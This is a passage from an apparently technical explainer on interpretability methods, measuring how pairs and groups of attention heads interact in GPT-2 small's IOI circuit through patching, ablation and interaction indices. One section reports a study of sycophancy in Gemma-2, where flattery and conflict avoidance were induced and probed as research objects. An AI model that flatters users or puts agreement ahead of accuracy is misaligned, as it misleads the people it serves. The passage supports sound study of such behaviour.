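| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
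| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Denoising head 9.9 alone, the strongest name mover, raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head does. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth by noising effect. The drop is small because the rest of the clean model makes up most of the loss, so the result is close to the OR pattern.

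Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, so a noising sweep would classify the head as harmful. It ranks third from the bottom among all 144 heads under noising but second from the top under denoising. An ideal OR gate would give an NIE of zero, so the negative NIE here suggests that later components more than make up for the loss of this head.

Heads 8.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11 show the AND pattern, with a PIE close to zero and an NIE made up almost entirely of INT. All nine of the IOI circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are among the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is among the top 26 by PIE. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE, so noising undervalues them. Switching from one ranking to the other would therefore only change which heads are missed.

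For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average, so a head's value on one sentence may be quite different from its average in the table.

### How the corrupted prompt decides what a sweep can find

Because patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts, Heimersheim and Nanda compare several ways of corrupting an IOI sentence. Applied to "Mary and John … John", where the right answer is "Mary", four of them give the following:

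| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Carol | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | The names and whether one occurs twice |

When the experimenter swaps Mary and John throughout, the four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising because the repetition stays in the same positions. The heads therefore send nearly the same signal in both runs, and patching one of them changes little. The signal does change when the experimenter uses Alice, Bob and Carol instead.

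Noising an induction head with the three-name prompt removes a signal that the rest of the clean model depends on. Denoising the same head has almost no effect, because the signal alone cannot produce the answer. Nanda describes a name mover's attention as a Boolean AND between the query, which carries information about the repeated name, and the keys, which carry the names in the sentence and their positions. If the corrupted sentence contains only Alice, Bob and Carol, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, even with the repetition signal restored.

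The choice of prompt can also make an AND gate look like a single component. Suppose C = A AND B, but the corruption changes only A. Noising A breaks the answer and denoising A restores it, so NIE and PIE are both 1 and INT is 0. The sweep finds A but doesn't show that A needs B. If the gate were an OR, B would still produce the correct answer on the corrupted prompt, so there would be no difference to explain.

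This is useful for studying one signal at a time. Nanda recommends prompts that differ in a single feature and share as much context as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest narrow differences for exploration, because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. Agreement between noising and denoising on two similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that the heads work independently.

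Denoising results are also harder to interpret when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. If the clean logit difference is x, the corrupted one is about −x, because the correct answer has changed from Mary to John. Nanda points out that setting all the logits to zero gives a difference of zero, halfway between the two, so a patch can appear to recover 50% of the performance just by damaging the corrupted run. Patching either of two components that contribute equally and additively would also give a score of 0.5, so the experimenter needs to check whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" fell.

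### What a single head's INT leaves open

Measuring INT takes little compute. For each prompt pair, GPT-2 small requires one clean run, one corrupted run and two patched runs for each of its 144 heads, or 290 runs in total. INT shows whether a head's effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole, but not which components it depends on. A value of +1 could mean that the effect requires one particular head, any one of several heads, or a whole group.

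Heads with similar INT values can have different partners and roles. Induction head 5.9 has an INT of +0.374 and negative name mover 10.7 has one of +0.365, yet their interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Three backup heads have negative INTs, but each has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are intact, so a negative INT does not show that a head can replace the name movers.

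Opposite dependencies can even cancel. Suppose that half of the output requires both A and B, while the other half requires either A or C:

Y = 0.5 × (A AND B) + 0.5 × (A OR C).

In the clean run, Y is 1. Noising A removes the first half and leaves the second, so the NIE is 0.5. In the corrupted run, Y is 0, and denoising A restores only the second half, so the PIE is also 0.5. INT is therefore zero, as it would be if A were additive, even though A belongs to two gates. To identify B and C as A's partners, an experimenter has to patch each of them together with A. The same limits apply to automated searches that score components or connections one at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that none of the three methods it tested found both inputs of a toy OR gate.

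## Testing a pair of components by removing both

A head's INT does not identify its partners. To test one suspected partner, an experimenter runs the model four times on the same prompt:

1. Leave the model intact and record its performance, Y₀.
2. Ablate A and record Y_A.
3. Ablate B instead and record Y_B.
4. Ablate both and record Y_AB.

Everything outside the pair recomputes its output in every run. The replacement values must stay the same across runs, so A's output gets the same replacement in run 4 as in run 2. If A feeds B, then B recomputes its output in run 2, but the experimenter overwrites B's output in run 4.

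### Computing the interaction

Each damage is a fall from Y₀, so D(A) = Y₀ − Y_A, D(B) = Y₀ − Y_B and D(A,B) = Y₀ − Y_AB. The pairwise interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages:

I = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B).

| Pair | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Additive, equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

D(A,B) − D(A) is the damage from ablating B when A is gone, so the interaction is the change in B's importance once A is missing. A positive value means B matters more without A, and a negative value means it matters less. Swapping A and B gives the same value.

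Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for MLP neurons whose output weights support the right answer to medical exam questions. As a side experiment in six models, they ablated attention heads and these neurons, separately and together, and measured the margin between the logit of the right option and that of the strongest wrong one. In the medical model AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads lowered the margin by 5.557, ablating the neurons lowered it by 2.071, and ablating both lowered it by 5.822. The interaction is 5.822 − (5.557 + 2.071) = −1.806. With the heads gone, ablating the neurons lowers the margin by only another 0.265, which is 87% less than with the heads intact. This is close to the AND pattern, as one would expect if the neurons mostly process information that the heads supply.

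Suppose that head A and MLP layer B form a serial pair whose outputs add up to the final score. A contributes 0.5 directly, and B contributes 1.5, of which 1 depends on A. Ablating A lowers the score by 1.5, the sum of its direct 0.5 and the 1 that B loses without A's input. Ablating B also lowers the score by 1.5, and ablating both lowers it by 2. I is therefore 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is A's effect through B with the sign reversed.

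### Two formulas with opposite signs

The graded definition of a gate uses v, the performance with only the listed components intact. Its version of the interaction, the presence form, is

v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

These are the same four runs under different names. Having only A intact means having B ablated, so v(A) = Y_B and v(B) = Y_A. The presence form is therefore Y₀ − Y_B − Y_A + Y_AB. Writing out the damages gives

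I = (Y₀ − Y_AB) − (Y₀ − Y_A) − (Y₀ − Y_B) = −Y₀ + Y_A + Y_B − Y_AB,

which is the exact negative.

The presence form suits experiments that restore components instead of removing them. It equals the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, all measured from the run with neither component intact. A joint gain above that sum therefore indicates an AND gate. In removal experiments, joint damage greater than the sum of the separate damages indicates an OR gate.

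Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the presence form for INT and the damage form for their cross-interaction of two components ablated together. The same sign has opposite meanings in the two forms, so a reader who interprets it the same way in both will mistake dependence for backup.

Two recent papers use "redundancy" for opposite results. Shreyas and colleagues subtract the sum of the individual damages from the joint damage and call a negative result redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026, a separate work from Wang and colleagues' IOI paper) calls joint damage above the sum "the signature of redundancy".

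Wang used the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads by how strongly they can read each other's outputs. One group of 30 contained all five of the heads that showed the strongest induction behaviour. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the prediction loss was on the copy. This gain was 12.40 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Ablating parts of the group destroyed the following shares of it:

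| Heads ablated | Gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The 24 heads other than 4.11 and the induction heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 | 72.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Head 4.11 and the other 24 heads have an interaction of 72.9 − 15.4 = +57.5 percentage points, so each matters far more when the other is removed. Wang compares this result with earlier findings on backup heads. Redundancy here means spare capacity, so one component can still work without the other.

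The same table also contains a negative interaction. The five induction heads and the other 25 have separate damages of 60.8% and 72.9%, which add up to 133.7%, but the joint damage is 94.7%, so the interaction is −39.0 points. Wang describes such parts as overlapping, and Shreyas and colleagues call this redundancy. The two ablations destroy some of the same performance, so adding up their damages counts that loss twice. The second ablation is redundant here because the first has already done most of the harm.

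Much of the −39.0 points comes from a ceiling. The separate damages add up to 133.7%, but there is little left to destroy once copying has stopped completely, so the interaction would fall to about −34 even if the two sets of heads were independent. GPT-2 medium avoids this problem because its separate damages, 4.7% and 75.4%, add up to only 80.1%. Ablating both sets there destroys 93.4%, an interaction of +13.3 points. The same kind of split therefore gives a negative interaction (OR) in one model and a positive interaction (AND) in the other.

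| Quantity | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise interaction, damage form | Negative | Positive |
| Pairwise interaction, presence form | Positive | Negative |
| INT, in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Positive | Negative |
| Cross-interaction, in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Negative | Positive |
| Synergy, in Shreyas and colleagues | Negative, called redundancy | Positive, called coupling |
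| Joint damage against the sum, in Wang | Below, called overlap | Above, called redundancy |

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) uses "interaction" in a different sense. It considers a head followed by the MLP in the same layer, and defines interaction as the error in predicting a joint ablation from frozen activations, which leave out the MLP's response to the loss of the head. This error is zero if the experimenter removes the MLP's whole output, because there is then no response to predict. The serial pair above would score zero by this definition and −1 in the four-run test.

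### How the scale can create a gate

The earlier example, in which two heads are additive in logits but look like an OR gate in probability, started from an intact logit difference of 4. Other starting points and measures give different results. The table uses the same two possible answers and the same two heads, each adding exactly 2 to the logit difference, and shows the damage from ablating either head alone or both, measured by probability and by KL divergence.

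| Intact logit difference | Probability: one, both | I | KL: one, both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.101, 0.482 | +0.280 | 0.073, 0.603 | +0.457 |
| 2 | 0.381, 0.762 | 0 | 0.328, 1.523 | +0.868 |
| 0 | 0.381, 0.482 | −0.280 | 0.434, 1.325 | +0.457 |

On the logit scale, every row has damages of 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is zero. On the probability scale, the pair looks like an OR gate in the first row and an AND gate in the last, because probability levels off near 1 and near 0. When the logit difference starts at 4, the first ablation lowers the probability only a little and the second lowers it much more. When it starts at 0, the first ablation causes most of the possible drop. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how confident the model was before ablation. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so measuring damage in probability would tend to make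 its additive heads look like backups for each other.

KL divergence gives the OR sign in every row. It starts at zero and grows roughly with the square of a small change. If ablations A and B shift the logit difference by small amounts d_A and d_B, and p is the intact probability of the right answer, then ablating A gives a KL divergence of about ½p(1 − p)d_A². Replacing d_A with d_A + d_B for the joint ablation and subtracting the two separate values leaves

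I ≈ p(1 − p) × d_A × d_B.

The sign depends only on whether the two ablations push the logit difference in the same direction. Two additive heads that both help look like an OR gate. If one helps and the other hurts, their effects partly cancel when both are ablated, and they look like an AND gate. A name mover and a negative name mover could therefore look like an AND gate under KL divergence even if they were additive in logits. With a full vocabulary, the product d_A × d_B becomes the covariance of the two sets of logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities.

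Prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, has a similar bias, which matters for Wang's figure of +57.5 points. The intact loss on the copied tokens is only 0.21 nats, close to the minimum, so the first ablation barely raises it. A rough check is to convert the average losses to log-odds, assuming that ablating head 4.11 alone or the other 24 heads alone leaves the loss on the first 128 tokens unchanged. The log-odds then fall by about 0.9 when head 4.11 is ablated, 3.2 when the other 24 are, and 10.5 when all are. The joint drop is 2.6 times the sum of the separate drops, compared with 4.7 times in the original units, so the loss scale accounts for only part of the effect.

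Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for single-component patching, partly because probability can miss components that hurt performance. In their IOI experiments with replaced names, logit difference detected both negative name movers, while probability detected only one.

Even on the logit scale, the final rescaling of the stream can make two independent heads interact. Suppose each head contributes 2, and removing either one shrinks the stream by 5%. The rescaling step then enlarges the remaining head's contribution to 2/0.95, or 2.105, although that head's output hasn't changed. Removing one head therefore does 1.895 of damage and removing both does 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 × 1.895, or +0.21. To rule this out, the experimenter can repeat the test with the rescaling factor held at its value from the intact run.

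### How averaging can hide a gate

Suppose that A and B form an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Removing A, removing B and removing both cause damages of 1, 1 and 1 on the AND prompts and 0, 0 and 1 on the OR prompts. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as for an additive pair. They are also the same if only A matters on half of the prompts and only B matters on the rest.

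Calculating the interaction for each prompt separates the three cases.

| Arrangement | D(A) on each prompt | I on each prompt | Average I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half AND, half OR | 1 or 0 | −1 or +1 | 0 |
| A on half, B on the other half | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares on every prompt | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An average near zero is weak evidence of additivity unless the individual values are also near zero. When they are not, sorting the prompts by template, name order or confidence may show where each relation holds.

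Plain averaging cannot create a gate from prompts that are all additive, because every prompt's interaction score is zero and so is their average. But dividing each prompt's score by its own clean-corrupted difference can distort the average. A prompt with a difference of 0.1 then gets forty times the weight of one with a difference of 4, so a tiny absolute interaction on that prompt can determine the overall sign. Dividing every score by the same constant changes the units but not the sign.

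### How the ablation method changes the answer

The interaction also depends on how strongly an ablation changes the component. Take a soft AND gate whose output is A × B, with both inputs at 1. Replacing either input or both with zero causes damage of 1 in each case, so the interaction is −1. Moving inputs only halfway to zero causes damage of 0.5 for either one alone and 0.75 for both, so the interaction is −0.25. The separate damages halve but the interaction shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a weaker ablation makes the pair look closer to additive.

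Published ablations vary widely in strength. To select neurons, Shreyas and colleagues used a mild edit that keeps the sign of each of a neuron's output weights but gives them all the same magnitude. They prove that this always changes the weights less than setting them to zero. The edit can show how much the model relies on differences in magnitude among the weights, but finding only a small interaction with it would be poor evidence that two whole neurons are independent.

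Two experimenters who both use "mean ablation" may also remove different information. The template averages in Wang and colleagues' IOI experiments keep whatever is constant at a given place in the sentence. In the copying test, Wang averaged over all positions as well as all prompts, so the replacement carried no information about position. Ablating a head that mainly signals position would do little damage under the first method if its signal is the same in every reference prompt, and more under the second.

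A more serious problem arises when an ablation puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. The risk is greatest when both components are ablated, because that makes the largest change. If the model still works after either ablation alone but breaks down after both, the interaction is positive even though neither component can replace the other.

In GPT-Neo, another small model in Wang's comparison, ablating the 32-head group destroyed 101.3% of the copying gain. Ablating 32 randomly chosen heads from outside the group destroyed 63.5%, or 97.1% when they came from the same layers as the group. Almost any large ablation disrupts copying in this model, so a joint effect is weak evidence about particular heads. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, random sets matched to the whole group destroyed a median of 1.9%. On ordinary text, ablating GPT-2 small's group raised the loss by 0.51 nats.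 The corresponding ablation of 184 heads in GPT-2 large raised it by 4.8 nats, a sign of much more general damage.

Noise can cause similar problems. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting an IOI prompt: replacing the second "John" with the other name, and adding large random noise to that token's vector. With noise, duplicate-token head 0.10 appeared harmful under both probability and KL divergence, although it helps with the task. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens, which gives the model a normal sentence. A pair test that took its replacement values from the noisy runs would carry over any disruption the noise had caused.

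Taking values from a normal prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. If a duplicate-token head and an induction head both signal that "John" has occurred twice, patching only one of them with its value from a prompt without repetition gives the model conflicting signals. Patching both removes the conflict. Some of the damage from patching either head alone may therefore come from the conflict, which would push the interaction towards the AND sign.

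### When patching and ablation disagree at the same place

Patching in a component's value from another prompt can give a very different result from removing its signal (ablating it). Khemais explains why with a simplified model in which a component adds a fixed direction to the stream, with a strength α that depends on the prompt. If one unit of that direction changes the output by β, then patching the component's value from prompt 1 into prompt 2 changes the output by β × [α(1) − α(2)], while ablating it on prompt 2 changes the output by −β × α(2).

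Patching thus measures a difference between two prompts, while ablation measures an absolute level. With β = 1 and strengths of 5 and 4.8, patching changes the output by 0.2 and ablation changes it by −4.8. With strengths of 2 and 0, patching changes it by 2 and ablation does nothing. The size of one effect therefore doesn't bound the size of the other. The two methods disagree because they leave different values in place of the original, not because one edits weights and the other edits activations. Khemais also shows that removing a direction from a single component's weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from that component's output.

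Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) measured a large gap of this kind in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2, a language model, system prompts designed to produce three styles of agreement: flattery, warm compliance and avoidance of conflict. For each style, they found the eight directions that best summarised how activations differed from those under a neutral prompt. They then added the directions to neutral runs and, in a separate test, removed them from sycophantic runs.

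| Style | Share of behavioural shift recovered by adding | Ablation score from removing |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Warm compliance | 0.86 | 0.063 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 | 0.012 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents these styles redundantly. An OR gate would produce this pattern, since any one route is enough to cause the behaviour and removing it leaves the others in place. But the two columns use different measures. The ablation score is the KL divergence after removing the directions, divided by the divergence after setting the whole layer to zero, with a correction for random directions. Zeroing a layer is a drastic change, so the denominator may be very large. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the shift when shifts are small. If this held for larger shifts too, a shift one quarter as large as the one from zeroing the layer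 would score about 0.06, close to the highest value in the table.

The removal also affected only the last token, so later layers could still have read the same information from earlier tokens. That would still be redundancy, but between positions rather than directions. To confirm an OR gate, the experimenter would need to identify a second route and measure the outcomes on the same scale with neither route removed, each removed alone, and both removed.

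Khemais looked for such discrepancies in circuits for the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a trained model about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Patching and ablation disagreed in most of the five cases tested, but the gap was weak or absent in at least one. An interaction was measurable in three of the five. Researchers therefore can't safely assume either that components always interact or that they can be treated separately.

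### Error bars on four runs

An interaction combines four measurements, so it is noisier than a single damage. If the four outcomes varied independently by the same amount across prompts, the interaction's standard deviation would be √2 times that of a single damage, and measuring it as precisely would take twice as many prompts. In practice, the outcomes rise and fall together because some prompts are easier than others. Calculating the interaction for each prompt before averaging removes this shared variation.

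Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare the IOI circuit with GPT-2 small's other heads in enough detail to show the benefit. The values after ± are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals.

| Ablation | Damage |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |
| Interaction | −2.52 ± 0.08 |

Treating the three damages as independent would give the interaction an uncertainty of √(0.14² + 0.08² + 0.15²), or ±0.22. The reported interval is about a third as wide. Getting the same precision from independent measurements would take seven or eight times as many prompts. A reader who calculates an interaction from three published averages therefore cannot work out its error bar from the published intervals.

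With enough prompts, almost any departure from additivity becomes statistically detectable, so the size of an interaction has to be judged separately from whether its interval excludes zero. The interval excludes zero for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies its information, but the smallest interaction is only about a thousandth of the normal logit difference.

An interval computed across prompts does not cover every source of uncertainty. Sentences from the same template are not independent, so resampling whole templates would usually give a wider interval. The interval also does not measure how the result would change with different replacement values.

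Shreyas and colleagues measured each interaction only once, so they had no error bars. They draw a tentative conclusion only for AlphaMed-8B, where the interaction was −1.806, and do not interpret the other five interactions, none of which was larger than 0.36 in magnitude. They also caution against dividing the interaction by the sum of the separate damages. In AFM-OpenMed, an interaction of only +0.122 gives a ratio of +0.678 because that sum was just 0.180. AlphaMed-8B's interaction is about fifteen times as large in magnitude, but its ratio is only −0.237.

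GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, so a complete search takes 10,441 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, 144 with one head removed and 10,296 with two removed. Even if every pair were additive, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 515 of them. The largest measured interactions would also tend to be overestimates, because pairs are more likely to rank highest when random error inflates their estimates. Choosing the pairs on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids this bias.

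### A procedure for testing a pair

The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Measure the logit difference in all four runs, and keep the two logits separately. If the joint ablation raises the wrong answer's logit but leaves the right answer's unchanged, the pair may be suppressing a competitor and not supporting the right answer. Add KL divergence or the loss on ordinary text only as a check for wider damage.

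2. Calculate the interaction on each prompt, using the same corrupted prompt for both components in the joint run. Draw several corrupted prompts for each clean one, so that an unusual replacement doesn't pass for an unusual sentence. Then examine the spread as well as the average.

3. Repeat the test with several baselines: template averages, values from prompts with unrelated names, and values from prompts that change only one signal. A sign that survives all three is good evidence of a stable relation. If the sign changes, compare the single damages first, because a baseline that leaves one component's signal intact can't test whether the other depends on it.

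4. Run the same test on random pairs. Match them to the original pair by layer and, as far as possible, by separate damage, since larger effects produce larger interactions on any curved scale. Wang used five random sets for each ablation, matched by size and layer. Five controls are enough to expose a fragile model, but a set no different from the controls would still beat all five by chance one time in six. With 99 random pairs, the chance of beating them all falls to one in a hundred.

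5. Publish all four outcomes along with the interaction and its interval. An interaction of +0.3 could come from two heads that do no damage alone and 0.3 together, or from two that each do damage of 2 and together do 4.3. The first pair is close to an OR gate, while the second is almost additive.

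## Gates with three or more components

A pair test can miss a gate that has a third member. Suppose heads A, B and C form a three-way OR gate, so any one of them is enough for success. Ablating A, B or both does no damage because C is still intact, and the same is true of the other two pairs. All three pairwise interactions are zero, as they would be for heads that play no part in the task. Only ablating all three heads together reveals the gate.

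### The triple term

The triple term is the part of the joint damage that the single damages and pairwise interactions leave unexplained:

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − [I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C)] − [D(A) + D(B) + D(C)].

Replacing each pairwise interaction with its definition gives the inclusion-exclusion formula:

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).

In a three-way OR gate, only ablating all three components does damage, so the triple term is 1 − 0 + 0 = +1. In a three-way AND gate, every ablation does damage of 1, so each pair term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and the triple term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The single damages sum to 3 and the pair terms to −3, so adding the triple term gives the actual damage of 1 from ablating all three.

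Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for noising. The damage from ablating a set is the sum of the single damages plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For a subset T, that term is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × D(R),

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, and |T| and |R| are the numbers of components. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, this gives 26 single damages and 67,108,837 interaction terms.

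### Why the sign depends on the order

The triple term is also the change in the interaction between A and B when C is ablated. The table shows this for several groups, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0.

| Success requires | A–B interaction, C intact | A–B interaction, C ablated | Triple term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Any two of the three | +1 | −1 | −2 |
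| C, or both A and B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the OR gate, ablating C turns A and B into an ordinary two-way OR gate. In the AND gate, ablating C already causes failure, so ablating A or B has no further effect. Ablating C raises the interaction between A and B by 1 in both cases, so the pair terms, not a positive triple term alone, show which gate is present.

In an AND gate of any size, the terms alternate in sign, with +1 for single components, −1 for pairs, +1 for triples and −1 for sets of four. An OR gate has only one non-zero term, +1 for the whole group. The highest-order term therefore distinguishes the two gates only when the group has an even number of members.

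The presence form swaps these patterns, so the AND gate has a single non-zero term, +1 for the triple, while the OR gate has +1 for each component, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. The triple term for a three-member group has the same sign in both forms, unlike the pair signs, which differ.

The meaning of a sign also depends on the measure. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates pair and triple terms for heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT from the statistical dependence between their outputs. A positive pair term in this analysis means the heads share information (redundancy), whereas a positive presence-form interaction means an AND gate. The analysis involves no ablation, so it cannot show whether one head could replace another.

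### Averaging over the other components

A pair test can also take the rest of the group into account by repeating the comparison with different components intact. Call the set of other intact components the context, T. The presence-form difference for A and B is then

Δ(T) = v(T,A,B) − v(T,A) − v(T,B) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, is a weighted average of Δ(T) over all contexts. In a group of n components, context T has weight |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, so the total weight is the same for every context size. With three components there are two contexts, C ablated and C intact, and each has weight ½.

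| Gate | Δ with C ablated | Δ with C intact | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 | −½ |
| Three-way AND | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | +½ |
| Any two of three | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |

Averaging makes the three-way OR gate detectable from pairs and gives AND and OR opposite signs. But when any two of the three components are enough, the two contexts cancel and the index is zero, as it is for additive components. A three-way AND gate also has the same index as a two-way AND gate of half the strength. The index shrinks as the group grows, because a pure gate of n components affects Δ in only one context. The index's magnitude is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/9 for a ten-way gate.

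### The exclusive-or result

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that different indices disagree about pairs even in a simple system. The system has three input bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs their exclusive-or (1 for an odd number of 1s). Ablating a bit means replacing it with a random bit.

If any bit is random, the expected output is ½ whatever the other two are. So v is ½ for seven of the eight combinations of intact and ablated bits, and it is the true output, 0 or 1, when all three bits are intact. For any pair, Δ is zero when the third bit is ablated, and it is the true output minus ½, which is ±½, when the third bit is intact. The Shapley interaction index is the average of these two values, +¼ or −¼.

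Two other indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, assign the whole effect to the triple and so return zero for every pair, but only if the experimenter calculates them to at least the third order. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions with fewer model runs, lists formulas for converting between indices. According to these formulas, a Shapley-Taylor calculation that stops at pairs would divide the triple term equally among the three pairs, giving ±1/6 each.

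Three additive inputs also give zero, and a weak two-way AND gate also gives +¼, so one signed number per pair is not enough to identify the relation.

The index changes sign because it uses the raw output, which should be 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. If v measured the output's accuracy instead, performance would improve only when all three bits were intact, and the index would be positive on every input. The truth table would then match that of a three-way AND gate with half the effect, so under random replacement no index calculated from those eight values could distinguish an exclusive-or from an AND gate.

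### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Instead of averaging over contexts, Aghilar and colleagues keep the extremes. For component i, let the gain in a context be the improvement from restoring i while that context is intact. They define three quantities:

- The unique part, U, is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part, R, is the gain when i is the only intact component in the group, minus U.
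- The synergistic part, S, is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when i is the only intact component.

The three add up to the largest gain. For a member of each of the three-way gates, they are:

| Gate | Gain with 0, 1 or 2 others intact | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive, equal shares | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

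The profile separates OR from AND but gives the same result for AND and "any two of three". A second version, which scores pairs of components, distinguishes these two gates. It records the largest positive Δ as synergy and the absolute value of the most negative Δ as redundancy. A pair from an AND gate scores 1 for synergy and 0 for redundancy, while a pair from an "any two of three" gate scores 1 for both. The Shapley interaction index returned zero for the "any two of three" pair because the Δ values from its two contexts cancelled.

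With squared error as the measure, U and R are zero and S is ½ for the exclusive-or. The theorem is exact but covers only this special case, and Aghilar and colleagues say that extending it would require separate analysis of other systems. They also trained small networks on the exclusive-or and report that their profile was about 411 times as large as the Shapley interaction index. The theorem predicts a ratio of 2 on any single input, because S is ½ and the index has magnitude ¼. The reported ratio is probably much larger because positive and negative values of the index cancelled when averaged over inputs.

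In a test on synthetic data with eight inputs of known roles, the average correlation with the true roles over five training runs was 0.978 for estimates of U and 0.912 for estimates of pair synergy. For redundancy, it was only 0.185 for single inputs and 0.261 for pairs. Redundancy should reveal OR gates, so the evidence that the method can find backups is much weaker than the evidence that it can find dependence.

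A head can also be "redundant" because its effect changes sign between contexts, rather than because other heads can replace it. In a test on 26 heads from the IOI task, restoring negative name mover 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.052 when the other 25 heads were ablated, but lowered it by 2.016 in the head's worst context. R is the difference between these two effects, so the head's R of 3.068 reflects the change in sign.

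The profile also depends on which heads the experimenter includes. Aghilar and colleagues first analysed ten IOI heads, measuring all 1,024 combinations under mean ablation. When they expanded the set to 26, the S of name mover 9.9 rose from 0.586 to 2.560. The gain from restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017, because restoring it alone now left 25 other heads ablated instead of nine.

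A full table for 26 heads would need about 67 million combinations, so large groups require sampling. Missing contexts can only raise the smallest observed gain and lower the largest, which makes R and S too small. Random error has the opposite effect, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. With ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts. If the errors were independent and there were no true interaction, the largest of the 256 measurements would be about 2.8 standard deviations above zero on average. Averaging the maxima from repeated experiments would not remove this bias.

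Aghilar and colleagues reduce the error by using the same context and replacement values for all four runs in a pair comparison. For the ten IOI heads, this cut the variance of the average interaction by a median factor of 886, compared with drawing them independently for each run. For the exclusive-or, it made the variance slightly larger.

### The cost of an exhaustive search

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 triples, compared with 10,296 pairs. Measuring every triple term takes 497,785 runs per prompt, including the runs for the intact model, single ablations and pair ablations. About 24,000 triples would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

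The time needed to test every triple of heads grows quickly with model size. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, which form about 178 million triples. Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds on one GPU to test one set of ablated heads on 120 questions. At that speed, testing every triple would take almost ten years.

Higher-order terms are also noisier. A pair interaction combines four outcomes, a triple term eight and a ten-way term 1,024. If each outcome has independent error with a standard deviation of σ, these terms have standard deviations of 2σ, 2.8σ and 32σ respectively. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact search is intractable for the models of most interest, and suggest using heuristics to narrow the search.

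### Grouping heads by role

Treating a group of heads as a single component narrows the search. The IOI circuit has seven role groups, so 128 runs per prompt cover every combination of groups and give the interactions of every order between them.

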